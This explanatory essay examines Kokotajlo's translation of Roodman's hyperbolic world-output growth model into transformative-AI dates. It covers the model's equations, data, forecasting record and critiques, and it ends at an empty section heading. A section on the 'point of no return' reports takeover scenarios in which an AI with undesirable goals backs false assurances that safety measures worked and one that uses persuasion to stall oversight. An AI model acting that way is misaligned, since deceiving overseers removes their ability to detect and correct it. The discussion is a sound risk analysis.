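# Kokotajlo's translation of Roodman's growth model into dates for transformative AI

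## The post and the growth model it starts from

In November 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published a short post titled *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*. Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Earlier that year David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had fitted a statistical model to estimates of GWP going back to 10,000 BCE. The fitted curve reaches infinity around the middle of this century. Kokotajlo asked what this curve would imply about when transformative AI (TAI), roughly software able to speed up world economic growth tenfold, would arrive. Using a ruler on Roodman's chart, he estimated a median date of 2037 and about a 20 percent chance by 2030.

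Before presenting the calculation, Kokotajlo warned, "I don't think we should use this model to predict TAI." The model is based on a very broad outside view, meaning it extrapolates from the general run of history and uses no facts about AI. He therefore thought it inferior to forecasts such as Ajeya Cotra's, which draw on more relevant information. He still thought it useful for rebutting people who call TAI improbable because it would be unprecedented or contrary to historical trends. He did not explain how the model works, and a reader complained in the comments about having to go to another post to learn that and to learn where the model might fail.

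### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

An economy grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays fixed. At 2 percent a year it doubles about every 35 years, however large it gets. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with the size of the economy. Suppose a second economy also starts at 2 percent, but its growth rate doubles whenever its size does:

| Size of economy | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, hyperbolic | Growth rate by then, hyperbolic |
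|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 200 | 35 | 25 | 4% |
| 400 | 69 | 37.5 | 8% |
| 800 | 104 | 43.75 | 16% |
| 1,600 | 139 | 46.9 | 32% |

In the hyperbolic case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times (25 years, 12.5, 6.25 and so on) add up to a total that approaches 50 years but never reaches it, so the equation passes every finite size before year 50, whereas exponential growth stays finite at every date.

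The best-known forecast of this kind was of world population, not economic output. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to population estimates covering two thousand years, in an article in *Science*. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 30 years in 1960, which under the formula would fall to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Each doubling time is roughly half the time left until the curve reaches infinity, as in the table.

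The predicted date, 13 November 2026, has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive, up from about 3 billion in 1960. The choice of an exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen's explanation that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way. According to a historian Gibbs interviewed, the curve matched world population tolerably well until about 1993. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the article with von Foerster and describes it as tongue-in-cheek, since von Foerster thought social, biological or ecological limits would take effect before the population became infinite.

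Roodman took up the same equation sixty years later and applied it to GWP. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), his plain-language account of the work, notes that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved, while growth in total output has slowed less. He also considered output the better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate, and innovation drives the acceleration in his model.

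### The equation without randomness

The technical paper, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, begins with a relation between the size of the economy and its growth rate:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is GWP and s is a constant that scales the growth rate. The exponent B, the scale effect, is how strongly the growth rate responds to GWP. If B is zero, the growth rate is always s and growth is exponential. Any positive B makes growth hyperbolic, which Roodman calls "superexponential". In the table above, B is 1.

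To solve the equation, it helps to track the quantity y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. Under the equation it falls by the same amount, sB, every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line must hit zero at some date, and when y^(−B) is zero, y is infinite. Call that explosion date T. With t for the current year, the solution is

y = (sB(T − t))^(−1/B)

and putting this back into the first equation gives

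growth rate = 1 / (B(T − t)).

The growth rate depends only on B and the number of years left before the explosion. With B at 0.55, close to Roodman's preferred estimate, growth is 0.18 percent a year a thousand years before the explosion, 1.8 percent a century before and 18 percent a decade before. Each doubling of GWP takes about two-thirds as long as the previous one.

This solution becomes a straight line when GWP is plotted on a logarithmic scale against the logarithm of the years remaining until T. Roodman drew such a chart with T set to 2047, and the historical estimates lie close to the line from 10,000 BCE onward. Even the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from it.

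The infinity depends on the choice of a power of y. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, for example when the growth rate rises with the logarithm of size. A record of accelerating growth is therefore not enough to establish an explosion date. The acceleration must also follow something like Roodman's curve.

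Economists usually explain why a larger economy would grow faster by pointing to ideas. Any number of people can use the same invention at once, whereas one farmer's use of a field keeps others off it. Roodman gives the example of an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and an output of one. Suppose reinvestment doubles all four. Output then quadruples, because there are twice as many ordinary inputs and each yields twice as much. With four times the output to reinvest, each input next rises by four units, from two to six, and output jumps to 36. Robert Solow's growth model from the 1950s, which economists still teach as standard, avoids this acceleration by assuming steady growth: technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects. In Roodman's version, output is reinvested in technology as well as in the other inputs, which generally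 makes the model unstable.

### Adding depreciation and chance

History is not a smooth curve, and Roodman wanted a model with room for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. He also hoped that randomness would make the explosion merely possible instead of certain. The full equation of Roodman's paper describes the change in GWP, dY, over a very short stretch of time, dt:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y · Y^(1+B)) dW

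The term sY^(1+B) is the earlier equation multiplied by Y, so that it gives an amount of growth instead of a percentage. It represents the reinvestment of output in whatever makes the economy productive. The term δY represents depreciation, and δ is normally negative because buildings wear out, people die and societies sometimes forget what they knew. Because the two terms have opposite effects, an economy below a certain level of output would shrink and one above it would grow explosively if chance played no part.

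The last term adds random shocks. dW is a step in a Wiener process, a continuous random walk in which small random movements accumulate over time. The constant σ scales the shocks, and the square root makes them grow with the economy, both in absolute size and as a share of GWP. With Roodman's fitted values, a typical one-year shock is about half a percent of GWP in 10,000 BCE and about 10 percent in 2019.

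Roodman chose that square root for convenience. It allows a change of variable that turns the equation into one familiar from finance, for which the exact probability distribution at every future date is known. He could then estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed series most probable, taking each figure given the one before. But B then governs both the acceleration and the size of the shocks. Roodman acknowledges that this may make the model overstate or understate how random economic history has been.

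### The data and the explosion date

The GWP series starts with $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars, and ends with $73.6 trillion in 2019. The starting figure is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, which the economic historian Angus Maddison took as the subsistence level. Until 1700, growth in the series comes mostly from estimated population, which rises about 150-fold, while income per person rises only from $400 to $658. For dates before 1500, Roodman had Maddison's income figures only for the years 1 and 1000, and he filled the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. He gave the most ancient figures about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are so uncertain. The researcher Ben Garfinkel disputes that the ancient figures show a smooth acceleration at all.

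Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the series. Two start a million years ago and two start in 10,000 BCE. In each pair, one version uses every annual figure since 1950, and the other uses one figure per decade plus the figure for 2019.

| Data used | Scale effect B | Median explosion date | Standard error of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 years |
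| From 1 million BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 years |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 years |
| From 10,000 BCE, one per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years |

He "mildly" prefers the last row. Starting in 10,000 BCE avoids treating people before and after the development of language as part of one process. Using one figure per decade excludes short-term swings around a trend, which he suspected were lowering the estimate of B. In this version B is 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05, and a statistical test firmly rejects plain exponential growth. Including chance in the model did not soften the explosion as hoped. Starting from GWP in 2019, the fitted model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that growth never explodes.

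The eight-year standard error measures how precisely the data determine the median date if the model is right. The table gives reason to doubt that it is. The spacing of the observations should make little difference in a correct model, but switching from annual to ten-yearly figures brings the date forward by 19 years in one pair and 26 in the other.

Errors in the ancient data seem to matter less. Roodman reran the preferred fit after shrinking every GWP figure in proportion to its uncertainty, so that the oldest fell to 37 percent of its original value and the newest hardly changed. This moved the explosion date to 2050, and inflating the figures by the same factors moved it to 2043. Each run pushes all the old figures in one direction, so the results suggest that consistent over- or underestimation matters little, but they are weaker evidence about errors that would change the shape of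 the ancient record. Using the economist Brad De Long's reconstruction of early incomes made a larger difference. With both series stopped in 2000, it moved the date from 2031 to 2022.

All these estimates are several years old. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, but it still has its original date of 15 June 2020, and its data end in 2019.

### The chart that Kokotajlo measured

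To show what the fitted model implies, Roodman simulated 10,000 possible futures from the 2019 level of GWP. Each simulation follows the equation forward in small steps, with its own random shocks and slightly different values of the model's four parameters, drawn at random from the range that the estimation leaves plausible. For every year, he drew lines at the 5th, 10th and 15th percentiles of GWP, and so on, and shaded the bands between them grey. Each band holds 5 percent of the simulated values.

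The black line through the middle of the fan is the median trajectory, which joins the middle value of GWP in each year. It is not one of the simulated histories, since the history that ranks in the middle in 2030 may not do so in 2035. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in GWP takes up the same height.

The chart's second fan shows another 10,000 simulations, which begin in 10,000 BCE and let the viewer compare the model with history. Actual GWP, in red, stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. That is a good fit over twelve thousand years, although growth in recent decades has been slower than the model would predict.

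The width of the fan reflects the randomness of events and the imprecision of the estimates. Roodman points out that it doesn't reflect the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. Any probability taken from the grey bands, including Kokotajlo's 20 percent, therefore holds only if the form is right.

### How Roodman reads the infinity

Roodman does not believe that GWP will become infinite in 2047 or at any other time. He takes the infinity as a sign that the model is being applied outside the conditions in which it works, and he looks for what it leaves out. Innovations take time to spread, but in the equation every gain feeds back into growth instantly. Ord, writing about feedback loops in AI research, argues that with such delays growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time needed to complete each loop shrinks towards zero. Output could still become enormous despite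 the delays, and Roodman names AI as the most plausible cause if it does.

The model also leaves out energy and natural resources. In one simulation with several inputs, Roodman added a stock of resources that nature slowly replenishes and economic activity uses up. Output took off as before, then crashed to nearly nothing because the boom had exhausted the resources. He does not offer this as a prediction either, partly because the people in the simulation keep investing in the same way as their economy collapses. But it does show that a model can reproduce the long acceleration of the past without output going to infinity.

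Roodman himself concludes that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, with no steady path to settle into. He thinks the usual expectation of moderate growth through this century understates the chance of a sharp break, upward or downward, which is a much looser claim than a date. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, written the month after his post, supposed that Roodman would probably agree that the projections should not be used to forecast TAI.

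## From the growth curve to a date for transformative AI

Roodman's model forecasts GWP and does not include AI. To derive a date for TAI from it, Kokotajlo needed a definition of TAI that refers to economic growth. He took one from Ajeya Cotra, Roodman's colleague at Open Philanthropy.

### Cotra's definition

Cotra defines TAI as software that would cause "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy" if people used it wherever it was profitable. She adds that if TAI arrives in year Y, the world economy would more than double by year Y + 4. In Filan's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she compared the change to the agricultural and industrial revolutions and described an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

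Cotra deliberately defined TAI by its effects. Open Philanthropy wanted a term for whatever could make AI extremely good or bad for the world, without first arguing about whether it would be one program or many, or whether it would have feelings. Cotra conceded to Filan that the definition is not concrete, because it does not specify what the software looks like or does.

The threshold is very high. Tom Davidson, in a report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, interprets Cotra's definition as growth of roughly 20 to 30 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. In the "extreme change" case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030, far short of a doubling in four years.

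The definition is also conditional. Software qualifies as TAI once it could speed up growth tenfold if widely used, but GWP reflects only its actual use. A TAI date read from a GWP curve therefore assumes that AI causes the acceleration and that it spreads almost as soon as it exists. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* gives reason to doubt that it would spread so quickly. He gives a 25 percent chance that it takes less than three years to go from AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them, and a 50 percent chance that it takes less than ten. With a delay of that length, TAI would exist years before its effect appeared in growth, and dates taken from GWP would be too late.

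### The median date

Kokotajlo starts from the point on the median trajectory where GWP is ten times its 2019 level, which he estimated by eye to be 2040, give or take a year. He used the tenfold level only to pick a place on the steep part of the curve from which to measure. It is not part of Cotra's definition, which concerns the economy's growth rate rather than its size.

He then marked 2037 and measured how far the curve rises between the two dates. The rise was about one-ninth of the distance between 1,000 and 1,000,000 on the logarithmic vertical axis. That distance represents three factors of ten, so the rise represents multiplication by 10^(1/3), or about 2.15. GWP therefore roughly doubles in the three years from 2037 to 2040. This satisfies Cotra's condition of more than doubling in four years, so Kokotajlo dated TAI to 2037.

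The formula for the smooth curve allows a check on the ruler. The calculation that follows is new and comes from neither Kokotajlo nor Roodman. It ignores shocks and depreciation, and uses a scale effect B of 0.552 and an explosion date of 2047. On the smooth curve, GWP doubles whenever the number of years left before the explosion shrinks by a factor of 2^B, which is 1.466. If a doubling takes D years, it must begin L years before the explosion, where

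L = D × 2^B / (2^B − 1) = 3.15 × D.

A three-year doubling therefore begins 9.4 years before 2047, in the second half of 2037. The same curve gives a date for every other reading of the definition:

| Event on the smooth curve | Year |
|---|---|
| A four-year doubling begins | 2034 |
| Growth passes 20 percent a year | 2037 |
| A three-year doubling begins | 2037–38 |
| GWP reaches ten times its 2019 level | 2039 |
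| A doubling in two and a half years begins | 2039 |
| Growth passes 30 percent a year | 2040 |

The ruler was accurate, but the definition is less precise, because its two halves give dates nearly six years apart. An economy growing at a steady 20 percent a year slightly more than doubles in four years, so the two halves nearly agree if growth jumps to a new rate and stays there. On a hyperbolic curve, however, growth keeps rising during the four years. The doubling that begins in 2034 starts with growth of only about 15 percent a year and ends with growth well above 20 percent. Kokotajlo's 2037 is in the middle of the range, at about the time growth passes 20 percent.

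The date of a tenfold increase in growth also depends on the starting rate. The smooth curve has GWP growing at 6.5 percent a year in 2019, about twice the actual rate. Growth would not reach ten times the curve's 2019 rate until 2044.

The choice of data matters more than any of this. The rule for a three-year doubling gives dates of about 2032, 2050 and 2061 when applied to Roodman's other three fits. Kokotajlo's date of 2037 depends on the version of the data that Roodman only mildly preferred.

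Another problem with taking a growth rate from the median trajectory is that Cotra's definition concerns growth within a single history. The median trajectory is not itself a possible history, so its slope is not the growth rate of any one future. A stricter method would find when fast enough growth begins in each of the 10,000 simulations, then take the median of those dates. The median trajectory does give the correct median explosion date, since median GWP becomes infinite in the year by which half the simulated futures have exploded.

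A date based on individual simulated futures might differ from 2037, because they fluctuate much more than the smooth curve. The typical shock in 2019 is about 10 percent, which is larger than the growth the curve predicts for that year. Some simulated economies would therefore double in four years by chance, long before the smooth curve does. It is unclear whether such a doubling should count as transformative AI, because Cotra requires software to cause it and the model doesn't include software as a cause of growth.

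### The chances by 2027 and 2030

Kokotajlo estimated the earlier dates by counting the chart's grey bands. In about 20 percent of futures, GWP was close to infinite by 2040, and in about 10 percent by 2037. On the median trajectory, TAI comes in 2037, ten years before the explosion in 2047. He subtracted the same ten years from the other dates and got a 20 percent chance of TAI by 2030 and a 10 percent chance by 2027. He said he made this extrapolation "perhaps-too-hastily."

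Whether ten years is the right interval depends on why the faster futures are fast. If they follow smooth curves with the same B and an earlier explosion date, the growth rate depends only on the years left until the explosion. A three-year doubling then always begins 9.4 years before the explosion, so Kokotajlo's subtraction of ten years is nearly exact. But on a smooth curve that explodes in 2037, the economy would already have been growing about 10 percent a year in 2019, roughly three times the actual rate.

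A future can also be fast because of good luck after 2019, which would probably shorten both the time before TAI and the time from TAI to the explosion. On the median trajectory, TAI arrives after 18 years and the explosion after 28. If the faster futures keep that proportion, those that explode by 2040 reach TAI by about 2032 or 2033, and those that explode by 2037 reach it by about 2030 or 2031. This would make the date for a 20 percent chance of TAI two or three years later, and the date for a 10 percent chance three or four years later. Roodman's simulations vary both the parameters and the shocks, so the chart alone doesn't show which correction is better. Kokotajlo's two figures are probably somewhat early even if the model is right.

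### The point of no return

Kokotajlo used Cotra's definition of TAI but did not agree with it. He wrote in the post that the point of no return is what matters for planning. He thought this point was reasonably likely to come several years before TAI in Cotra's sense, though it could also come several years after.

He had explained the idea the month before in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. The point of no return is when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. In one of his examples, a developer has an unreleased superhuman AI and doesn't know how to align it, meaning how to give it goals that people would want it to have. Competitors will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. Nobody can now prevent an AI takeover, though it might still be years away. In another, weaker systems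 spread through the economy and make so much money that slowing them down becomes politically impossible. In the last, AI is good at little except persuasion, and it leaves public debate so factional that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risks seriously.

Only the example of weaker systems spreading through the economy involves faster growth. Kokotajlo also allows that people may lose influence over several years rather than on a single day. The date of the point of no return depends on who is trying to influence events and what they can do, so it might come later for a government than for a small research group. Unlike GWP, points of no return have no statistical series to which a curve could be fitted.

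### Why growth might come too late

In December 2020 Kokotajlo set out the full case in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that AI capabilities would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, each after some delay. Nobody should expect the two to coincide without showing that they need similar capabilities and involve similar delays. He compares forecasting AI from GDP to predicting fossil fuel use by extrapolating global temperatures.

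Several of his scenarios depend on how much AI costs or how long economic change takes. New AI abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run would be useless for replacing ordinary workers, but it might be worth the money to a political faction. Speeding up the whole economy may also require developing new products, building factories and fighting established firms, which takes time, whereas Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. In a later addition to the essay, Kokotajlo credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, with suggesting that regulation might keep AI from transforming the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around the rules. Rival governments might also keep their best systems off the market.

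Kokotajlo argues that an AI with undesirable goals would not have to conquer anything, because it would only need the authorities to keep ignoring the few people worried about it. Many respected people would probably already be assuring the authorities that the safety measures had worked, and the AI could simply support those assurances.

A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* later gave a more specific version. The commenter expected that if powerful AI were only four years away, developers would use ten million AI workers as AI researchers instead of spreading them across the economy. Algorithmic progress would then compound, and the point of no return would arrive before AI had automated much other work.

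Kokotajlo acknowledges that these possibilities are not conclusive, but argues that having many of them makes it more likely that at least one comes true before growth accelerates. The version on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, includes the natural objection that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so some acceleration should come first. Kokotajlo replies that a noticeable acceleration would require AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30 percent, and that by then it could well have automated the tasks needed for at least one route to a point of no return. The 30 percent figure is only an illustration, and his reply does more to show that a point of no return could come before the acceleration than that it probably would.

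The definition of acceleration also matters here. When a commenter raised this, Kokotajlo said he meant growth noticeably above present rates, perhaps 9 percent a year or more. Roodman's smooth curve passes 9 percent in 2026, more than a decade before Kokotajlo's date for TAI plus the three years its doubling takes. If growth followed that curve, people would see a long warning in the economic statistics, but in Kokotajlo's scenarios growth doesn't follow it.

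Kokotajlo applies the same reasoning to "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming importance. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed calling takeoff slow if GWP doubles within four years before it first doubles within one. Kokotajlo describes a world in which profitable AI products give people years of warning, but the products spread so slowly that growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period of growth near 30 percent. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, although people had time to notice the danger. In his opposite example, a government suddenly builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon overcomes its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so the takeoff is slow by the same test. Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by what helps people respond, such as small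 failures that serve as warnings, widespread concern about the risks and many competing AI projects.

### The European precedent and the replies

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical example and marks its dates on Roodman's chart. In the year 1000, nobody could have said whether Western powers, Eastern powers, or neither would dominate the world. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas and the Philippines, and their ships and coastal forts controlled the oceans. He thinks the rest of the world had by then passed its point of no return. The industrial revolution began only later, around 1760, and GWP growth did not really pick up until about 1850. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy, since other cases might fit as well or better.

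A commenter on another copy of the essay objected that Europe was already growing unusually fast by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14 percent a year. At that rate a population doubles every 500 years and would have grown about 4,000-fold between 5000 BCE and 1000 CE, while the usual estimates of world population growth over that period are closer to 50-fold. An observer who followed the leading countries would have seen signs of the coming change that didn't show in the world total.

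Kokotajlo agreed that the GDP of the most technologically advanced countries is a better measure than GWP, because growth will presumably accelerate there first. He maintained that an observer would first have noticed a new kind of growth in about 1700, and that the point of no return had already passed by then. But he said the exchange had made him think the industrial revolution was weaker evidence than he had supposed for a wide gap between growth and the point of no return. Using those countries' GDP also weakens the link to his own calculation, which uses GWP. Roodman fit his equation to GDP per person in France as a stand-in for the economic frontier, but the 2037 date does not come from that fit.

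In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett added evidence for Kokotajlo's view. He quoted a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on technologies with very wide uses, such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. Firms have to reorganise to use them, which can be so costly that output and productivity fall at first. If AI followed the same pattern, growth might even slow just after TAI arrived.

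According to Kokotajlo's later review of the essay, Christiano still expected GWP to accelerate before the point of no return. He argued that AI products would take far less time to develop than earlier products did, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions existed. The disagreement is largely about whether AI spreads through the economy faster than it improves. Past technologies support Barnett's expectation of delay, but Christiano argued that AI could shorten that delay.

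Kokotajlo called the value of leading AI companies a significantly better proxy for what matters than GWP when he was asked to consider it as an alternative. Investors can raise the price of a company long before its products change total output, so slow deployment would affect this measure less.

Real GDP may not reflect an AI boom even after deployment. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, explains that statisticians calculate GDP growth as an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by each good's share of spending. If output of a good rises by 50 percent in a year, it adds 25 percentage points to growth when it takes up half of all spending, but only half a point when it takes up 1 percent. As some goods become abundant and people spend more of their money on others, measured growth can slow down while the capacity to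 produce greatly accelerates. In Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, an interview, Trammell says that "real GDP is not a quantity." GDP statistics could therefore fall short of Cotra's threshold even if AI had transformed the world by any ordinary standard, and switching from GWP to the GDP of leading countries would not help.

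## How the model's predictions have fared

Kokotajlo's main reason for not taking 2037 too seriously was the model's poor record. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* lists the explosion dates the model gives when fitted only to data up to a given year. The last column below is an addition, calculated from Roodman's GWP series.

| Data up to | Explosion date | Years ahead | Average annual growth since the row above |
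|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2029 | 89 | – |
| 1950 | 2045 | 95 | 0.6% |
| 1960 | 2020 | 60 | 4.7% |
| 1970 | 2010 | 40 | 5.0% |
| 1980 | 2014 | 34 | 3.8% |
| 1990 | 2022 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 2000 | 2031 | 31 | 3.1% |
| 2010 | 2038 | 28 | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 2047 | 28 | 3.6% |

The model's predicted date moved 35 years closer between 1950 and 1970, when the world economy grew by about 5 percent a year. It has moved later ever since, by 37 years between 1970 and 2019, or about three years for every four that passed. Four of the nine predicted dates have passed.

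Nobody made these forecasts at the time. Roodman's model relies on estimates of past GWP that did not exist in 1940 or 1970. He also chose its form knowing how the twentieth century had turned out, so the test is probably lenient.

Kokotajlo gives no source for the table, but two of its rows match Roodman's paper, where the preferred series gives 2031 with data through 2000 and 2047 with data through 2019. The accompanying chart also counts years back from 2047, as Roodman's charts do. The figures probably come from rerunning his preferred fit without the later data.

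Kokotajlo compares the slipping date to the joke that fusion power is always twenty years away. The comparison fits recent years better than the whole period. Over the whole period, the wait until the predicted date fell from 40 years to 28, and at that average pace it would reach zero in the 2130s. But half of the reduction came in the 1970s, and there was none between 2010 and 2019.

In the formula for the smooth curve, the time left before the explosion depends on the level of GWP, so any growth shortens the wait. Growth at the predicted rate shortens it by a year every year, but growth at half that rate shortens it by only about half a year, so the predicted date moves about half a year later.

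Roodman reports a scale effect B of 0.595 for the fit to data ending in 2000. With that value and an explosion date of 2031, the smooth curve has GWP growing almost fivefold between 2000 and 2019, but GWP only doubled. Putting the actual 2019 level into the same curve moves the explosion to about 2040, which accounts for roughly half of the slip from 2031 to 2047. Re-estimating the model with the slow years included lowered B to 0.552 and accounts for the other half.

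### Roodman's test of each observation

In a more formal check, Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700, simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820, and compared them with actual GWP in 1820, which was $741 billion. That figure was at the 95th percentile, so only about one simulated economy in twenty had grown more. He did the same for 14 dates between 1600 and 2019, each time using only the earlier data.

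If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 100, and a high one would not make the next more likely to be high. Instead, high and low values come in runs. The figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are all above the 90th percentile, although the fit used for 1870 already included the fast growth up to 1820. The last four, from 1990 onwards, are all low. Roodman concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than earlier history would suggest.

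Roodman's paper also tests whether the percentiles from a single fit to all the data are evenly spread, and whether they are independent of each other. His preferred fit passes the first test, though he suspects this is only because it has few observations. It fails the second, since a pattern this strong would appear less than 1 percent of the time if the percentiles were independent. The fits that use annual data after 1950 fail both tests.

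The lack of independence is the more serious failure for forecasting. Roodman's equation treats random shocks as independent, so a slow decade leaves GWP lower than it would have been but does not make another slow decade more likely. A forecast from 2019 therefore starts with the correct level of GWP and then assumes average shocks, even though growth had been below the model's predictions for decades.

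### Why the model predicts 7 percent growth

Davidson pointed out in 2021 that the model's median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7 percent, even though the model was fitted to data running to 2019. World output had grown by about 3.5 percent a year over the previous two decades, and output in the richest economies by about 2 percent.

The forecast is so high because the equation predicts growth from the level of GWP, without separately considering how fast GWP has been growing. In the fitted model, the growth rate doubles each time GWP rises about 3.5-fold. GWP was far higher in 2020 than for most of the twentieth century, so the predicted growth rate is higher too.

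Davidson measures the size of the error in doublings of the growth rate. Going from 2 percent to 7 percent takes 1.8 doublings, and another 1.8 lead to 24 percent, which is about what Cotra's definition of TAI requires. A model that starts at 7 percent has therefore skipped half the distance. It has also skipped the slower half, as the smooth curve shows:

| Rise in the growth rate | Time it takes on the smooth curve |
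|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 45 years |
| 4% to 7% | 19 years |
| 7% to 14% | 13 years |
| 14% to 24% | 5 years |

The steps up to 7 percent take about 65 years, and those from 7 to 24 percent take only 18.

Davidson tested how the forecasts would change if the model started from lower growth. In the unadjusted model, the median year in which growth first reaches 30 percent is 2043. Multiplying the model's growth rate by two-sevenths at every step, so that growth starts at 2 percent, moves that year to 2110. Another method, whose result depends on an arbitrary choice of timescale, gives dates between 2120 and 2140. With growth of 3.5 percent in 2020, the median is about 2075.

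The last of these is the closest comparison with the original, since Roodman's model describes world output and 3.5 percent was world output's growth rate. Starting from 2 percent makes more sense for someone who expects world growth to fall to the rate of the richest economies as poorer countries catch up. Kokotajlo's 2037 is about when growth passes 20 percent on the smooth curve. If the curve starts from 3.5 percent growth in 2019, growth instead passes 20 percent in the early 2060s, and if it starts from 2 percent, around 2100.

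Davidson would give these adjusted versions more weight than the original when forecasting the next few decades from growth data alone, but he does not claim that the adjustments improve the model. If recent growth has been unusually slow and is about to return to the long-run pattern, treating it as normal overcorrects. He also allows that facts about AI, which none of the versions include, might justify expecting a faster and more sudden acceleration than Roodman's model predicts.

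### The years since 2019

Growth since 2019 tests the model on data that could not have influenced its fit. On the smooth curve, GWP in 2026 is 68 percent above its 2019 level and growing at nearly 9 percent a year.

Roodman used world growth rates from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to extend his series beyond 2010. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), from April, shows that world output fell by 2.7 percent in 2020 and grew by 6.7 percent in 2021. Output then grew by between 3.3 and 3.8 percent a year through 2025, with growth of 3.1 percent forecast for 2026. These rates imply a rise in GWP of about 23 percent from 2019 to 2026, roughly a third of the rise on the smooth curve. The forecast for 2026 was still 3.1 percent in October, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

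The Covid-19 pandemic explains little of the shortfall. Seven years of growth at 3.4 percent, the rate the IMF gives for both 2024 and 2025, would have raised GWP by only 26 percent.

Even so, these seven years are weak evidence against the model on their own, because its random shocks are large and accumulate. With Roodman's fitted values, about one in six simulated futures would have GWP in 2026 at or below its actual level. The result is more significant because GWP was also low relative to the model's predictions in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019.

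The predicted explosion date has also continued to move later. Putting the 2026 level of GWP into the smooth curve, without re-estimating the model, moves the explosion from 2047 to 2051. Re-estimating with the new data would probably move it later still, as it did for the years after 2000.

### A later median and a wider spread

For anyone who wants to use the model without taking it literally, *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* suggests moving the median "significantly back from 2037" and significantly increasing the variance, because growth seems to go through periods when it is slower or faster than the model predicts. The world is now in a slow period, which will probably continue, so the explosion date will probably keep moving later. But a fast period could begin at any time, and Kokotajlo thinks TAI would then be imminent. In a later edit, he added that TAI could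 itself cause the shift to faster growth.

This fits the runs in Roodman's test better than the original model because one slow decade can make another more likely. Davidson's adjustments give some idea of how far the median might move, but they do not allow for a sudden switch to faster growth. Kokotajlo gives no figures for the new median or spread.

Much depends on the missing figures. If the slow period has a fixed 1 percent chance of ending each year, the median wait is 69 years and the chance of a switch within ten years is 10 percent. If the yearly chance is 3 percent, the median wait is 23 years and the chance within ten years is 26 percent. The correction could therefore move the median by decades while leaving the chance of an early date close to Kokotajlo's original 20 percent by 2030.

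Past growth does little to narrow this range. A slow period from 1970 to 2019 would have a 61 percent chance at the lower rate and a 22 percent chance at the higher one, which only mildly favours the lower rate. Going further back doesn't help much, because Roodman's test finds only one clear fast run and one clear slow one. Roodman says it is hard to know whether the slowdown is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause."

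As Kokotajlo states it, the correction describes the record but cannot yet be tested, because both continued slow growth and a sudden acceleration would be consistent with it. Growth since 2020 has matched his expectations, but it would have looked much the same if the slowdown were permanent. A testable version would define a fast period and state the chance of one beginning each year. Each further slow year would then count against the higher estimates of that chance.

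His later edit makes even this version harder to use for forecasting TAI. If TAI starts the fast period, then when that period begins depends on progress in AI, and it might not be predictable from GWP figures for the slow years before it.

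## What past growth can say about when AI arrives

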